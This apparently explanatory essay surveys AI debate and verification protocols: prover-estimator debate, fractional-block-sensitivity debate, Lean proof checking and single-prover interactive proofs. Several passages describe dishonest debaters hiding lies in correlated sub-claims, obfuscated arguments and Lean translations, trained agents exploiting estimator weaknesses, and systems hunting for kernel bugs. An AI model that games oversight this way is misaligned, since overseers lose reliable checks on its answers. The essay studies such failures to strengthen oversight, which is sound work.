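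A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens when Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. In the example, if she had multiplied the two primes herself, she could pick the interval that contains the smaller one, say that 90% is too high, and gain 0.9. She would come out ahead despite exposing her own false claim. Irving replied that the protocol is meant for two debaters with the same knowledge, such as two copies of one model, and that Bob must know what Alice knows. Letting Bob see her context or reasoning would help. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

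### How small errors add up

Bob can also lie about a true claim. He might say the conclusion is doubtful and spread that doubt so thinly over the sub-claims that he is only slightly wrong about each. Whether this works depends on the argument.

Suppose twelve studies have tested a drug, and the agreed rule is to accept the drug if at least seven are sound and support it. Eight do, so the conclusion is false only if at least two of those eight turn out false. If Bob's probability for each study is off by at most ε, then on average at most 8ε of the eight turn out false. Since a wrong conclusion requires at least two false studies, its probability is at most 8ε/2 = 4ε.

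Bob can reach that limit. He puts the eight studies into four pairs and says that each pair has a 10% chance of failing together, and that no two pairs ever fail at once. Each study then has a 90% chance of being sound, only ten points from the truth, but the chance that all eight are sound, as the case for the drug requires, falls to 60%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion comes out wrong with probability at most ρε whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth. The truth counts as 100% for a true sub-claim and 0% for a false one. In the drug example, ρ = 4. If only seven studies supported the drug, a single failure would overturn the conclusion, and ρ would be 7. With all twelve in support, six would have to fail, so ρ would be 2. The smallest possible ρ always equals the split's fractional block sensitivity, a number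 theorists already used for other purposes.

The July 2026 correction concerns which probabilities have to be close to the truth. The definition above uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each study fails. The 2025 definition used conditional probabilities, the chance that a study fails given the answers drawn before it, and considered only cases in which all of them were within ε of the truth. It therefore left out Bob's trick with the pairs, because once one study in a pair has failed, the other is certain to fail. Without such links between the studies, an error of ten points on each could overturn the conclusion about the drug at most 19% of the time, compared with 40% when he uses pairs.

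The old definition also required ρ to be less than 1, so that errors shrank at every level. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 example of a stable argument, 90% confidence in each sub-claim should give about 95% confidence in the conclusion. Under the corrected definition, ρ can't be less than 1 if any set of errors could change the conclusion, since all the sub-claims in that set might fail together with probability ε. Errors can therefore grow from the sub-claims to the conclusion, but by no more than a factor of ρ.

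Correlated errors in the evidence were already a concern before the correction. The 2025 paper used a majority vote among pieces of evidence to prove that stable arguments exist whenever every human judgement has enough independent pieces supporting it. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, describes a hypothetical case where all the pieces rely on the same flawed source. Each piece is wrong only as often as the theorem allows, but they are all wrong together, so checking them one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge would have to know whether pieces of evidence are independent, and that they have no general way to establish this.

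### Why the stakes rise

The designer chooses ρ in advance, and the stake grows by a factor of ρ each round. The opening bonus is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, the first round has a stake of 1/ρᵈ, and the judge's final answer has a stake of 1. In the drug example, ρ is 4 and there is one split, so the three amounts are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice truthfully says the drug works. The table shows what she earns on average against three versions of Bob if she always says his numbers are too low.

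| Bob's estimate for the drug | His estimate for each sound study | Bonus | First round | Judge's answer | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 60% | 100% | 0.0375 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1375 |
| 60% | 90%, failing in pairs | 0.0375 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1375 |

Lying about the drug saves Bob 0.025 of the bonus. If he then tells the truth about the studies, he contradicts himself and loses 0.1 in the first round. If he keeps his story consistent, Alice picks one of the eight studies, the judge finds it sound, and he loses 0.1 there.

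The consistent lie has shrunk from forty points to ten on the way down, but the stake has grown from 1/4 to 1, so the penalty is the same. If the stakes were equal, Bob could tell a large lie with almost no penalty by passing it down through many rounds. After ten splits with ρ = 4, a forty-point lie can shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of a point.

The general proof is the same sum with letters. Let e_k be Bob's error on the claim with stake 1/ρᵏ, and let e_{k−1} be his largest error on its sub-claims. By stability, the outcome of the round is wrong with probability at most ρe_{k−1}. Alice therefore earns at least

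(e_k − ρe_{k−1})/ρᵏ = e_k/ρᵏ − e_{k−1}/ρᵏ⁻¹.

Alice always picks the sub-claim on which Bob is furthest from the truth, so e_{k−1} is also his error in the next round. When we add up the rounds, the second term of each cancels the first term of the next, leaving only e_d/ρᵈ, where e_d is his error on the original question. That error reduced Alice's bonus by a smaller amount, e_d/ρᵈ⁺¹. Bob's best choice is to be honest, and an honest Alice averages at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹.

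### What the theorem guarantees

The corrected theorem has two halves.

- Completeness: suppose that on all but a share γ of questions, Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim in her argument, and that on all but a share γ, her splits are ρ-stable. Then she has a strategy that earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on all but 2γ of the questions, averaged over the random draws, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has.
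- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who needs only a limited amount of extra computing and who holds her average payoff to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The designer can make the margin η as small as they like, but a smaller η means more work for Bob. The second half does not depend on stability or on whether anyone can answer Alice's sub-claims, so it holds even if a dishonest Alice makes her argument as fragile and obscure as she wants. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say they need stability for usefulness but not for safety.

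Suppose γ is 1%, η is 1% of the honest payoff, and each player falls short of the best they could do by at most 1% of the honest payoff. Alice then gets fewer than 5% of questions wrong. A developer can also use the soundness bound to monitor training. If Alice averages 98% of the honest payoff against a Bob who is playing well, she must be right on at least 97% of questions. A low average could mean that she is lying, or that she is honest but has no stable argument.

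### How Bob finds numbers that Alice cannot beat

For each of Alice's sub-claims, Bob only needs to give a probability of error that she can't tell from the truth, which is easier than knowing whether the sub-claim is true. Similarly, a weather forecaster who says 30% doesn't know whether it will rain, but the forecast is still good if no critic with the same information can make money betting against it.

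The proof builds Bob's probabilities by repeated correction. With q sub-claims there are 2^q possible patterns of yes and no, and Bob starts by giving each pattern the same probability. He then searches for a simple test, using Alice's own abilities, that separates his probabilities from the correct answers by more than a small amount δ on average. If Alice can tell that claims of a certain type are true much more often than he says, for example, he shifts his probabilities for claims of that type. Each correction improves his probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the number of corrections has a limit, which depends on q and δ but not on how hard the sub-claims are to settle. Bob stops when no such test remains.

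Alice computes her direction and her choice of sub-claim with the same abilities, so her earnings in each round are also such a test and can be at most slightly above zero. Her only other payment is the opening bonus. Bob's opening estimate matches her answer about as often as the truth does, so this bonus is proportional to how often she is right.

Nobody could carry out this construction, because every correction compares Bob's numbers with the correct answers, which the debate is supposed to find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it only to prove that a good Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him.

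### The cost at nine sub-claims

The proof bounds the size of Bob's circuit, in which any gate may run Alice, by a constant times

q × 2³^q × n × d² / η²,

where the exponent of 2 is 3q and n is the length of the question. The large factor appears because Bob's estimates cover every pattern of answers explicitly. With nine sub-claims there are 512 patterns, and 2²⁷ is 512³, or about 134 million. Multiplying by q gives 1.2 billion, before counting the length of the question, the rounds or the margin. Each additional sub-claim multiplies 2³^q by eight. For the twelve studies of the drug it comes to about 69 billion, and for a review of 99 papers it would be about 10⁸⁹. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant. This is awkward, since votes among many pieces of evidence are the most natural stable arguments.

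The margin matters as well. It has to be smaller than 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or the soundness bound would allow a liar to earn as much as an honest player. Since the bound divides by η², each extra round multiplies Bob's cost by about ρ², while it makes the full argument nine times longer. For nine studies of which five must support the conclusion, the comparison looks like this:

| Studies in support | ρ | Growth of Bob's cost per round | Growth of the full argument per round |
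|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 7 | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 9 |

By this bound, the protocol can take less work than going through the whole argument only if at least seven of the nine studies agree at every level. Even when all nine agree, it saves work only on very long arguments. For a question of 1,000 bits, a margin of 1% of the honest payoff, and the unstated constant set to 1, Bob's work drops below the length of the argument at 45 rounds, when the argument has about 10⁴³ steps.

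Brown-Cohen and colleagues claim only a polynomial saving, which describes how the required resources grow. The bound is also an upper limit. A trained network would not store a table of 512 patterns and might need much less, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that. In the comments on the 2025 post, Jacob Pfau, a researcher on scalable oversight, suggested that the proof that small Bobs exist may be too weak to matter in practice.

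### True arguments that lose

Alice can lose with a correct argument if it is not stable. Suppose every claim in a correct proof rests on nine others that must all hold, so ρ should be 9, but the designer of a ten-split debate has set ρ to 4. Bob says that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one of the nine parts is wrong, but that he can't tell which. He gives each part an 8/9 probability of being true, and he divides his doubt evenly in the same way at every level. His probabilities are always consistent, and by the last round they are off by 1/9¹⁰.

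Alice has told the truth throughout but earns only 1/9¹⁰, about 830 times less than the honest payoff of 1/4¹¹. If the margin η is 1% of the honest payoff, her earnings fall below it, so training may not distinguish her from a liar.

Bob would give the same numbers for an obfuscated argument that was false, so the protocol can't distinguish the two cases and rejects both. Alice needs only one stable argument for each true answer, so she can look for another argument for the same conclusion. If no stable argument exists, Bob wins. Li and colleagues later proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do much better on obfuscated arguments.

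The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions. In the example with the ten intervals, Alice's claim was false, but she still finished ahead nine times out of ten, and her rare large losses cancelled her gains only over many debates. A developer who trains a model on thousands of questions can use such payoffs as a reward, but a company that wants to know whether one particular contract is sound can't conclude much from one debate.

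### Alice has to commit first

The theorem describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that does best when the other, the follower, sees it and plays the best reply. In prover-estimator debate Alice leads, because Bob builds his numbers by testing them against her particular strategy. If she changes it, his old numbers may no longer work. An honest Alice's strategy, by contrast, works against any Bob.

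A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. Bob had one in the original debate, at least in theory, since he could always dispute a part that was false. Li and colleagues call the Stackelberg condition technically much weaker than requiring a dominant strategy, and say that training towards dominant strategies is more stable and tractable. Under the Stackelberg condition, a developer would have to update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from games against something close to his best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this, and suggest reading Bob's estimates from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its next word.

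Learning systems may not reach the equilibrium that the rules reward. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports controlled experiments on the prover-estimator game in which the agents settled on degenerate strategies. Some exploited weaknesses in the estimator, and others ended in equilibria that carried no information. Guan and Hou attribute this to gradient-based training, which doesn't reliably lead to the rewarded equilibrium.

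Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worried about judges with a consistent bias, such as rating every claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims and picks among them, so she could steer the debate toward claims on which people's answers contradict each other. Bob would then have to disagree with either the judge or his own earlier estimate, and he would be penalized either way. Irving agreed that such bias is a big issue for both amplification and debate.

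### Does the title claim too much?

Beth Barnes, who had described obfuscated arguments in 2020, commented under the 2025 post that the technical work impressed her but that the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, was "a bit misleading". She didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts, and she believed the authors were going to change the title. Irving replied, "I agree with this!" The corrected paper of July 2026 still has the same title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

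When Pfau asked Barnes why she was unmoved, she said she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because rejecting every suspicious argument is enough for soundness. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples from 2020.

Her objection seems right for the examples that depend on every step. Prover-estimator debate still improves on the rule of siding with Bob whenever he insists on an error, because it doesn't let him beat a true argument that is stable. How much this helps depends on how many true answers have stable arguments.

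Barnes saw two ways forward. One was that obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because debaters can usually find a compact and stable argument for what they know. But she thought exceptions were easy to find, and mentioned Christiano's example of a model that learns to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. The other was that someone might design a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters could quickly tell which part would contain a flaw if there were one. Mathematicians can often do this with a proposed lemma because they understand the concepts behind it, but no such understanding exists for the intervals of possible factors.

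## Which arguments can be checked this way at all?

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a debate protocol that accepts the same arguments as prover-estimator debate but gives Bob a simpler job than estimating how likely each sub-claim is to be right. He either shows that a small number of wrong answers could overturn Alice's conclusion, in which case she loses at once, or picks one of her sub-claims at random, and the debate continues there.

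In the drug example, where at least seven of the twelve studies must support the drug, Alice answers "yes" for eight and "no" for four. If her conclusion is false, at least two of the eight "yes" answers are wrong, so if Bob picks one of the eight at random, he has at least a 2/8 = 1/4 chance of picking a wrong one.

Random picking works much less well when the vote is close. In an example from Li and colleagues, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do and the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers are wrong, so Bob has about a 26% chance of picking a wrong one. If she says that exactly 50 do, a single wrong answer could change the result, and his chance may be as low as 1 in 50.

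The designer therefore sets a limit, ρ, on how fragile a split may be. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one yes or no. Under the agreed rule, her answers must produce the answer she has already given for the claim.
2. Bob calculates how easily wrong answers could overturn her conclusion. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws a sub-claim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. It becomes the next claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave to it.

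After d rounds, the judge answers the question that is left, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

The agreed rule must also reject misleading splits. If Alice lists twelve favourable studies and leaves out eighteen others, even a lopsided vote among the twelve doesn't settle the claim. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify that correct answers to the sub-claims would give the correct answer to the claim. The rule may reject some valid splits that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

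### The number behind Bob's choice

Bob's calculation gives the fractional block sensitivity of the split. A block is any set of sub-claims, and it is sensitive if reversing all of Alice's answers in it would reverse her conclusion. In the drug example, any two of the eight supporting studies form a sensitive block, but no single study does.

Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that for every sub-claim, the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight possible:

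maximise the sum of all w_B, where, for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i add up to at most 1.

This is a linear program, meaning that its goal and conditions are all weighted sums. Splitting the eight studies into four pairs, each with a weight of 1, gives a total of 4.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual. Here, the dual puts weights t_i on the sub-claims instead of the blocks:

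minimise the sum of all t_i, where, for each sensitive block, the weights of its sub-claims add up to at least 1.

The condition is met if each of the eight supporting studies has a weight of 1/2 and the other four have a weight of 0, because every sensitive block contains at least two of the eight. The total weight is again 4.

The two totals can only meet at the best value of each. Since every sensitive block contains sub-claims with a total weight of at least 1,

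sum of w_B ≤ sum over blocks of w_B × (weights t_i in B) = sum over sub-claims of t_i × (weights w_B of blocks containing i) ≤ sum of t_i.

The block weights can therefore total at most 4, and the sub-claim weights must total at least 4. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first program as a fractional packing of the blocks and the second as a fractional hitting set. The maximum of the first always equals the minimum of the second.

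Bob divides each study's weight by the total to get its probability. The eight studies each get 1/2 ÷ 4 = 1/8, and the four that Alice answered "no" get 0. In prover-estimator debate, a dishonest Bob used the four pairs from the first program to spread a forty-point lie over eight studies, which is why that protocol's ρ is also 4.

The weights can be uneven. Suppose the drug must also pass a test that its trial data are authentic. That sub-claim is a sensitive block by itself, so it gets a weight of 1, raising the total to 5. Bob now picks the authenticity claim one time in five and each of the eight studies one time in ten. He has at least a 1/5 chance of picking a wrong answer, whether the data are fake or two studies are flawed. If he picked evenly among the nine claims, he would catch fake data only one time in nine.

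When Alice answers "yes" k times in a vote that needs m yeses, the value is k/(k − m + 1), because at least k − m + 1 of those answers must be wrong to change the conclusion. The table shows the value for several splits.

| Agreed rule | Alice's answers | Weights | Value | Bob's chance, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 7 of 12 studies | 8 yes | 1/2 on each yes | 4 | 1/4 |
| Most of 99 papers | 66 yes | 1/17 on each yes | 3.9 | 26% |
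| Most of 99 papers | 50 yes | 1 on each yes | 50 | 1/50 |
| All q steps | All yes | 1 on each step | q | 1/q |
| All q steps | One no | 1 on the no | 1 | Certain |

The last two rows show how much easier it is to attack a chain of reasoning than to defend one. If Alice says that a chain fails, she has to name a bad step, which Bob can then check directly, but if she says that it holds, an error could be in any step.

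For an unusual rule, Bob may have to consider up to 2^q − 1 blocks for q sub-claims, or 4,095 for twelve. A vote needs only the division above, so a review of 99 papers is easy to handle. In prover-estimator debate, the bound on Bob's work for the same review was about 10⁸⁹.

According to Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, Tal and, independently, Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced fractional block sensitivity and showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, Aaronson's randomized certificate complexity. That quantity is closely tied to how many places a randomized checker must look to verify an untrusted proof.

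### Why a lie survives only so often

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is false and her split passes the sensitivity test. Let B be the set of sub-claims she has answered wrongly.

1. B contains at least one sub-claim, because correct answers would have combined into the correct answer for the claim.
2. Reversing her answers in B makes all of them correct, which reverses her conclusion. So B is a sensitive block.
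3. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ. Bob picks a sub-claim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

If he does, the next round starts with another false answer and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, including debates she loses earlier by failing a test.

Alice gains nothing by knowing where the flaw is, even if she planted it herself and Bob knows nothing about medicine. Irving conceded that in prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob has to know whatever Alice knows.

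With three levels of twelve studies, the full argument ends in 12³ = 1,728 questions for the judge. The chance that one debate catches a lie, 1/ρᵈ, is 1/4³ = 1/64. Bob therefore has about a 63% chance of catching a lie within 64 debates, and a 99% chance within 293. In general, Li and colleagues need about ρᵈ log n debates, ignoring constant factors, to make a missed lie very unlikely on a question of length n.

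The comparison with 1,728 makes the saving look larger than it is. A checker who wants certainty needs only 343 questions (7³), because seven sound studies are enough at each level. Debate does better on deeper arguments. With ten levels, the checker would need about 282 million questions for certainty, and debate would need about 4.8 million for a 99% chance.

Human error makes it harder to catch a liar by running many debates. If the judge wrongly rejects one correct answer in a hundred, an honest Alice would win 293 debates in a row only about 5% of the time. The designer could compare loss rates instead, since an honest Alice would lose about 1% of her debates and a lying Alice at least 2.5%. But with five levels, a lie adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the loss rate.

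Bob may be able to spare the judge most of this work. The theorem counts questions about human judgement, but a debater who can predict people's answers could settle most of them privately, as the 2023 protocols assume. He could run the debates against copies of Alice, predict the judge's final answer in each, and show the judge only one that he expects Alice to lose. The judge would then answer a single question. Bob would still have to run about ρᵈ debates, so the method is practical only if a machine can run that many.

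### Why no protocol can do much better

In the three-level example, Alice says that eight of the twelve sub-claims hold at every split, so 8³ = 512 of the final questions support her conclusion. To overturn it, someone would have to reverse two answers at the top, two under each of those, and two under each of those again, for a total of 2³ = 8 final questions. A checker who picks one of the 512 at random has an 8/512 = 1/64 chance of picking one of a particular eight.

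Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't help. However a checker chooses, there is some set of eight questions that gets at most 1/64 of its checks. If people's answers to those eight were reversed, the correct verdict would be reversed too, but a checker who asked none of the eight would see the same debate and reach the same verdict.

Li and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. If every split has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who is wrong with probability at most ε must ask at least

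(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 5%, that is 58 questions, while repeated debates need 191 for a 95% chance of catching a lie. The checker in the proof has every advantage. It combines the judge with an honest Bob, sees the whole argument in advance, and may talk to Alice as much as it likes.

Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the bound applies to each argument separately, and not only to the hardest ones. It depends on two assumptions:

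- Human judgement is a black box, so the only way to learn what a person would say about a question is to ask that question.
- All the final questions are different. If every step of a chain rested on the same question, one answer would settle the whole chain.

Real arguments may break either assumption. A long legal analysis might return to the same disputed definition a hundred times, and a person's answers about one clause usually give some information about similar clauses. A protocol that used these patterns could need fewer questions, but it would depend on the patterns holding.

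The bound also applies only to the particular argument being checked, so it doesn't rule out a shorter argument for the same conclusion. For example, a fast primality test can determine whether a number is prime without searching for its factors.

### When every step is needed

In an ordinary deduction, the conclusion follows only if every step is right. A chain of 1,024 steps, halved ten times, asks at each split whether both halves hold. The value of such a split is 2, and

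2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The bound requires at least 922 questions for an error rate of 5%, however the debate is organised. Repeating the debate at random takes about 4,700 debates for a 99% chance of catching an error, while a judge who reads all 1,024 steps is certain to see it.

According to Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes thought such arguments were excluded altogether, which was correct under the definition of stability at the time. Under the corrected definition, halving a chain passes any test with ρ of at least 2, so Alice can present the chain, but the debate saves no work.

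A robust argument can contain short chains and still be practical to check. Suppose each supporting study in the drug example rests on four steps that must all be right. The values multiply, so the value for one level of studies and their steps is 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 48 steps in all. Adding a fifth step to every study raises the value to 20.

Li and colleagues defend the limit on fragile arguments by saying that people should distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements and could be overturned by any one of them. The arithmetic supports this for close votes. If a person judges each paper correctly 99% of the time, the chance of judging all 50 correctly is only about 61%. An argument with 66 supporting papers, by contrast, could still hold after sixteen mistakes. In a mathematical proof, though, a careful mathematician may be almost certain of each step, and the protocol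 doesn't account for that.

### How this fits with the PSPACE theorem

The lower bound is compatible with DEBATE = PSPACE, under which a judge who checks one step can settle a chain far longer than 1,024 steps, because the two results count different questions. Li and colleagues count every question about human judgement that the judge or Bob asks. The earlier theorem limits only the judge, so Bob may work out all 1,024 answers himself before pointing to the false one.

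This works well for a chain of 1,024 steps, because a machine can predict 1,024 answers quickly and a person then answers only one question. It also works for the 2023 contract example, in which 990 of 1,000 clauses had to be fair. If Alice says that all 1,000 are fair, the value is 1,000/11, or about 91, so random picking would take hundreds of debates, while a Bob who predicts the lawyer's answers can go straight to an unfair clause.

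This protocol asks people only one question, but the debaters' work still grows like qᵈ, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. Bob can't predict every answer in a chain of 10¹⁵ steps, so debate saves work only if he has a faster way to tell which half is false. He has to choose the false half correctly about fifty times, and if he chose at random, his chance of getting every choice right would be one in 10¹⁵.

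An honest Alice must already have a shortcut of this kind, because the completeness theorem requires her to answer every sub-claim she proposes. A Bob with the same abilities could answer those sub-claims too. A dishonest Alice avoids this by choosing sub-claims that neither of them can answer, such as claims about the factors of a large number. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit the fact that Bob can solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes hopes for something similar, a protocol that recognises when debaters would know where a flaw is.

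### A guarantee for each question

The new protocol and prover-estimator debate accept the same arguments, but they promise different things about them.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional-block-sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to work out | Probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth | Weights from a linear program |
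| Does Bob need to know what Alice knows? | Yes | No |
| What happens to a false claim | It earns little on average over many questions | It loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ every time |
| Solution of the game | Stackelberg equilibrium | Dominant strategies |

The difference in the fourth row matters most to the company with one contract to check, because the guarantees of prover-estimator debate hold only on average. In the new protocol, the only chance is in Bob's own random choices, so if a false claim would survive 293 debates less than 1% of the time, that holds for this contract as well as for contracts in general.

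Honesty is a dominant strategy for Alice when she has a robust argument for the correct answer, because she then wins every debate whatever Bob does. Li and colleagues also call Bob's prescribed strategy dominant, which is only approximately true. If Alice always hid her lie in the first study and Bob knew it, he would do better to pick that study every time than to pick at random. But picking at random guarantees him a minimum chance of success, whatever Alice does. Over enough debates he almost certainly wins, so another strategy would gain him almost nothing.

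Honesty can be a poor strategy for Alice when she has no robust argument. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, so her conclusion is true, and the limit ρ is 4. If she reports 50, she fails the sensitivity test and loses every time. If she reports 66, she passes, but 16 of her answers are false. Bob picks one of those 24% of the time, so she wins about three debates in four.

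If Alice has to win 17 debates in a row, the exaggeration succeeds less than 1% of the time, but the accurate report never does. A developer who rewarded each debate separately would teach her to exaggerate on questions like this. Letting her decline to answer, with a smaller penalty than for losing, would remove the incentive, but the system would then leave such questions unanswered.

### Sending mathematical steps to a proof checker

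Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling mathematical and scientific claims differently. A mathematical proof depends on every step, while a scientific conclusion usually rests on many pieces of noisy evidence. Alice could write her mathematical sub-claims as formal proofs in Lean and use debate for the rest. They hope that all relevant problems fall into these two classes, but they call this hope optimistic.

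A formal proof removes the checking that debate can't reduce. When Alice writes a 1,024-step deduction in Lean, a program checks every step, so an error can't go unnoticed. The judge then only has to decide whether the formal statement means the same as her original claim. Bob can therefore focus entirely on the translation into Lean, and the value falls from 1,024 to 1, though Alice still has to write the whole proof.

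Lean's guarantee depends on a small core program, the kernel, which checks the finished proof again. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* put its size at a couple of thousand lines. Because the kernel checks the proof, the guarantee doesn't depend on the reliability of the AI that found it. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes this arrangement on real software. The pipeline translates cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, two AI systems prove that the code meets its mathematical specification, and the kernel checks every proof.

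The kernel can contain mistakes. The Lean developers' *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* describes a bug that let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. They had a fix an hour after the report and attribute the bug to the program, not to the theory behind it. Triggering it required sending a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing Lean's ordinary checks. Dishonest systems trained to win would have reason to look for such bugs, so a developer would want several independently written checkers. Even that isn't a complete defence, because a repository on the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem, had also passed a week-old version of the main external checker.

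The translation is the larger weakness. Naskręcki (2026), in a university lecture, warns that Lean can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, distinguish writing a formal statement from proving it. Benchmarks for theorem provers supply the statement and test whether a system can prove it, but someone who starts from ordinary language has to write the statement too. The audit tool *ProofGate* also checks for vacuous problems. For example, any theorem about all prime numbers between 24 and 28 is true, because there are none.

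In a debate, Bob would attack the translation. It is much smaller than the proof, but it can also be a chain. If the formal statement relies on twenty definitions that must all match their ordinary meanings, its value is 20. A dishonest Alice would put her error in the translation, perhaps in a definition that looks standard but differs in one condition.

Some arguments fit neither class. A legal opinion may depend on hundreds of judgements all being right, and Lean can't check whether a clause is fair. Doubt about such arguments is often justified. If a person gets each judgement right 99.9% of the time, a chain of 1,024 of them is entirely right only about 36% of the time. Even where people are more reliable than that, a true argument of this form can't be checked this way until there is a Bob who could find any error there was without searching every step.

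## Could one AI be checked without an opponent?

Debate depends on two equally able systems with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful. Real systems may not meet these conditions, so Chen and colleagues remove Bob, the opponent. Alice makes a claim and a judge questions her. The judge is now a computer program that can ask people questions, and its guarantee must hold no matter how dishonest Alice is.

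The proof of IP = PSPACE also needs only one prover, but its algebra doesn't work on steps that a person has to judge or on computations that look things up in a huge outside source. Chen and colleagues give the example of a judge who wants to verify the output of a web-trained model while looking up only a few entries.

### When the verdict depends on every answer

No single-prover protocol can cover every computation of this kind. In the random oracle model, everyone can consult the same black box, which gives each new question a random answer. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that no succinct argument in this model, meaning a proof much shorter than the computation it supports, can cover every computation that consults the box.

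Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty to computations whose output depends on every answer. For example, suppose a program asks the box a million yes-or-no questions and reports whether the number of yeses is odd. Alice picks one question at random, pretends its answer is the opposite, then does exactly what an honest Alice would do if that were the real answer. So the judge can detect her false proof only by asking the box that question, and a judge who asks 1,000 questions has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so.

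### Computations that survive some wrong answers

Chen and colleagues therefore consider only robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes its output. Like Li and colleagues, they distrust a verdict that a single human mistake could overturn.

Suppose an AI system reports that most of a million customer complaints were justified. At a minute per complaint, a person would need more than eight working years to check them all. If 60% of the complaints are justified, 100,000 answers would have to change to make the report false, so changing 1% of them would not affect the result. If 50.5% are justified, 5,000 changes would make it false.

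The theorems require robustness on every possible input, but the protocol doesn't test for it. The guarantee doesn't cover close votes, and the judge may not know that a vote is close. The designer can address this by requiring a margin. If the judge accepts only lists of answers with at least 52% yeses, and the protocol shows that at most 1% of the answers are wrong, then at least 51% of the complaints are justified. But Alice then can't prove a true report when the actual share of justified complaints is between 50% and 52%.

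### Checking a sample of the answers

The protocol is simplest when all the questions are known at the start, as they are for the complaints:

1. Alice follows the instructions and keeps a list of every question and its answer.
2. She gives the judge an interactive proof that this list leads to her verdict. The proof takes the answers as given, so it contains no human judgement and the algebra works.
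3. To finish checking that proof, the judge needs to see a few entries in the list, and Alice sends them.
4. The judge puts those questions to people and rejects the claim if any answer differs from hers.
5. Alice gives a second proof that these are the questions the instructions would ask at those places in the list, so she can't swap a hard question for an easy one.

Step 2 uses an interactive proof of proximity, in which the judge reads only a small part of the list. This weakens the guarantee, because the proof reliably fails only if more than a fraction ε of the entries would have to change for the list to support the verdict.

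Robustness makes this guarantee enough. If Alice's verdict is false, it isn't supported by the true list or by any list that differs from it in at most a fraction ε of its entries. The proof would then almost certainly fail on the true list. Alice can't substitute another list, because steps 4 and 5 reject any entry that differs from the true one.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Some questions arise only once people have answered others. Suppose the program numbers the justified complaints in order and then asks about every tenth one, "Was the refund adequate?" Which complaints it asks about depends on a million earlier answers about whether complaints were justified.

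Changing one early answer shifts the numbering, so the program may ask about different complaints from there on. Chen and colleagues count this as one wrong answer, as long as the list includes people's real answers to the new questions. The computation is robust if none of these knock-on changes alters its verdict.

Alice can no longer prove directly that she has listed the right refund questions, because they depend on human answers. A proof of proximity for the first stage would still let her cheat, because it shows only that her refund questions follow from *some* list of answers close to the true one, and there are many such lists. When the judge asks for the 500th refund question, Alice could alter a few early answers so that it is about a customer who got a good refund. For the next entry, she could alter different answers.

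To stop this, Alice has to send a checksum of each stage's list at the start. A checksum is a string computed from the list, and no two lists that are both close to the true one have the same checksum. This ties Alice to a single version of each list before she knows which entries the judge will want. The judge then works backwards through the stages:

1. Alice proves that the two lists lead to her verdict and match their checksums. The judge samples entries from both and puts the questions to people.
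2. She proves that the sampled refund questions follow from the first list, which must again match its checksum. The judge samples a few more first-stage entries.
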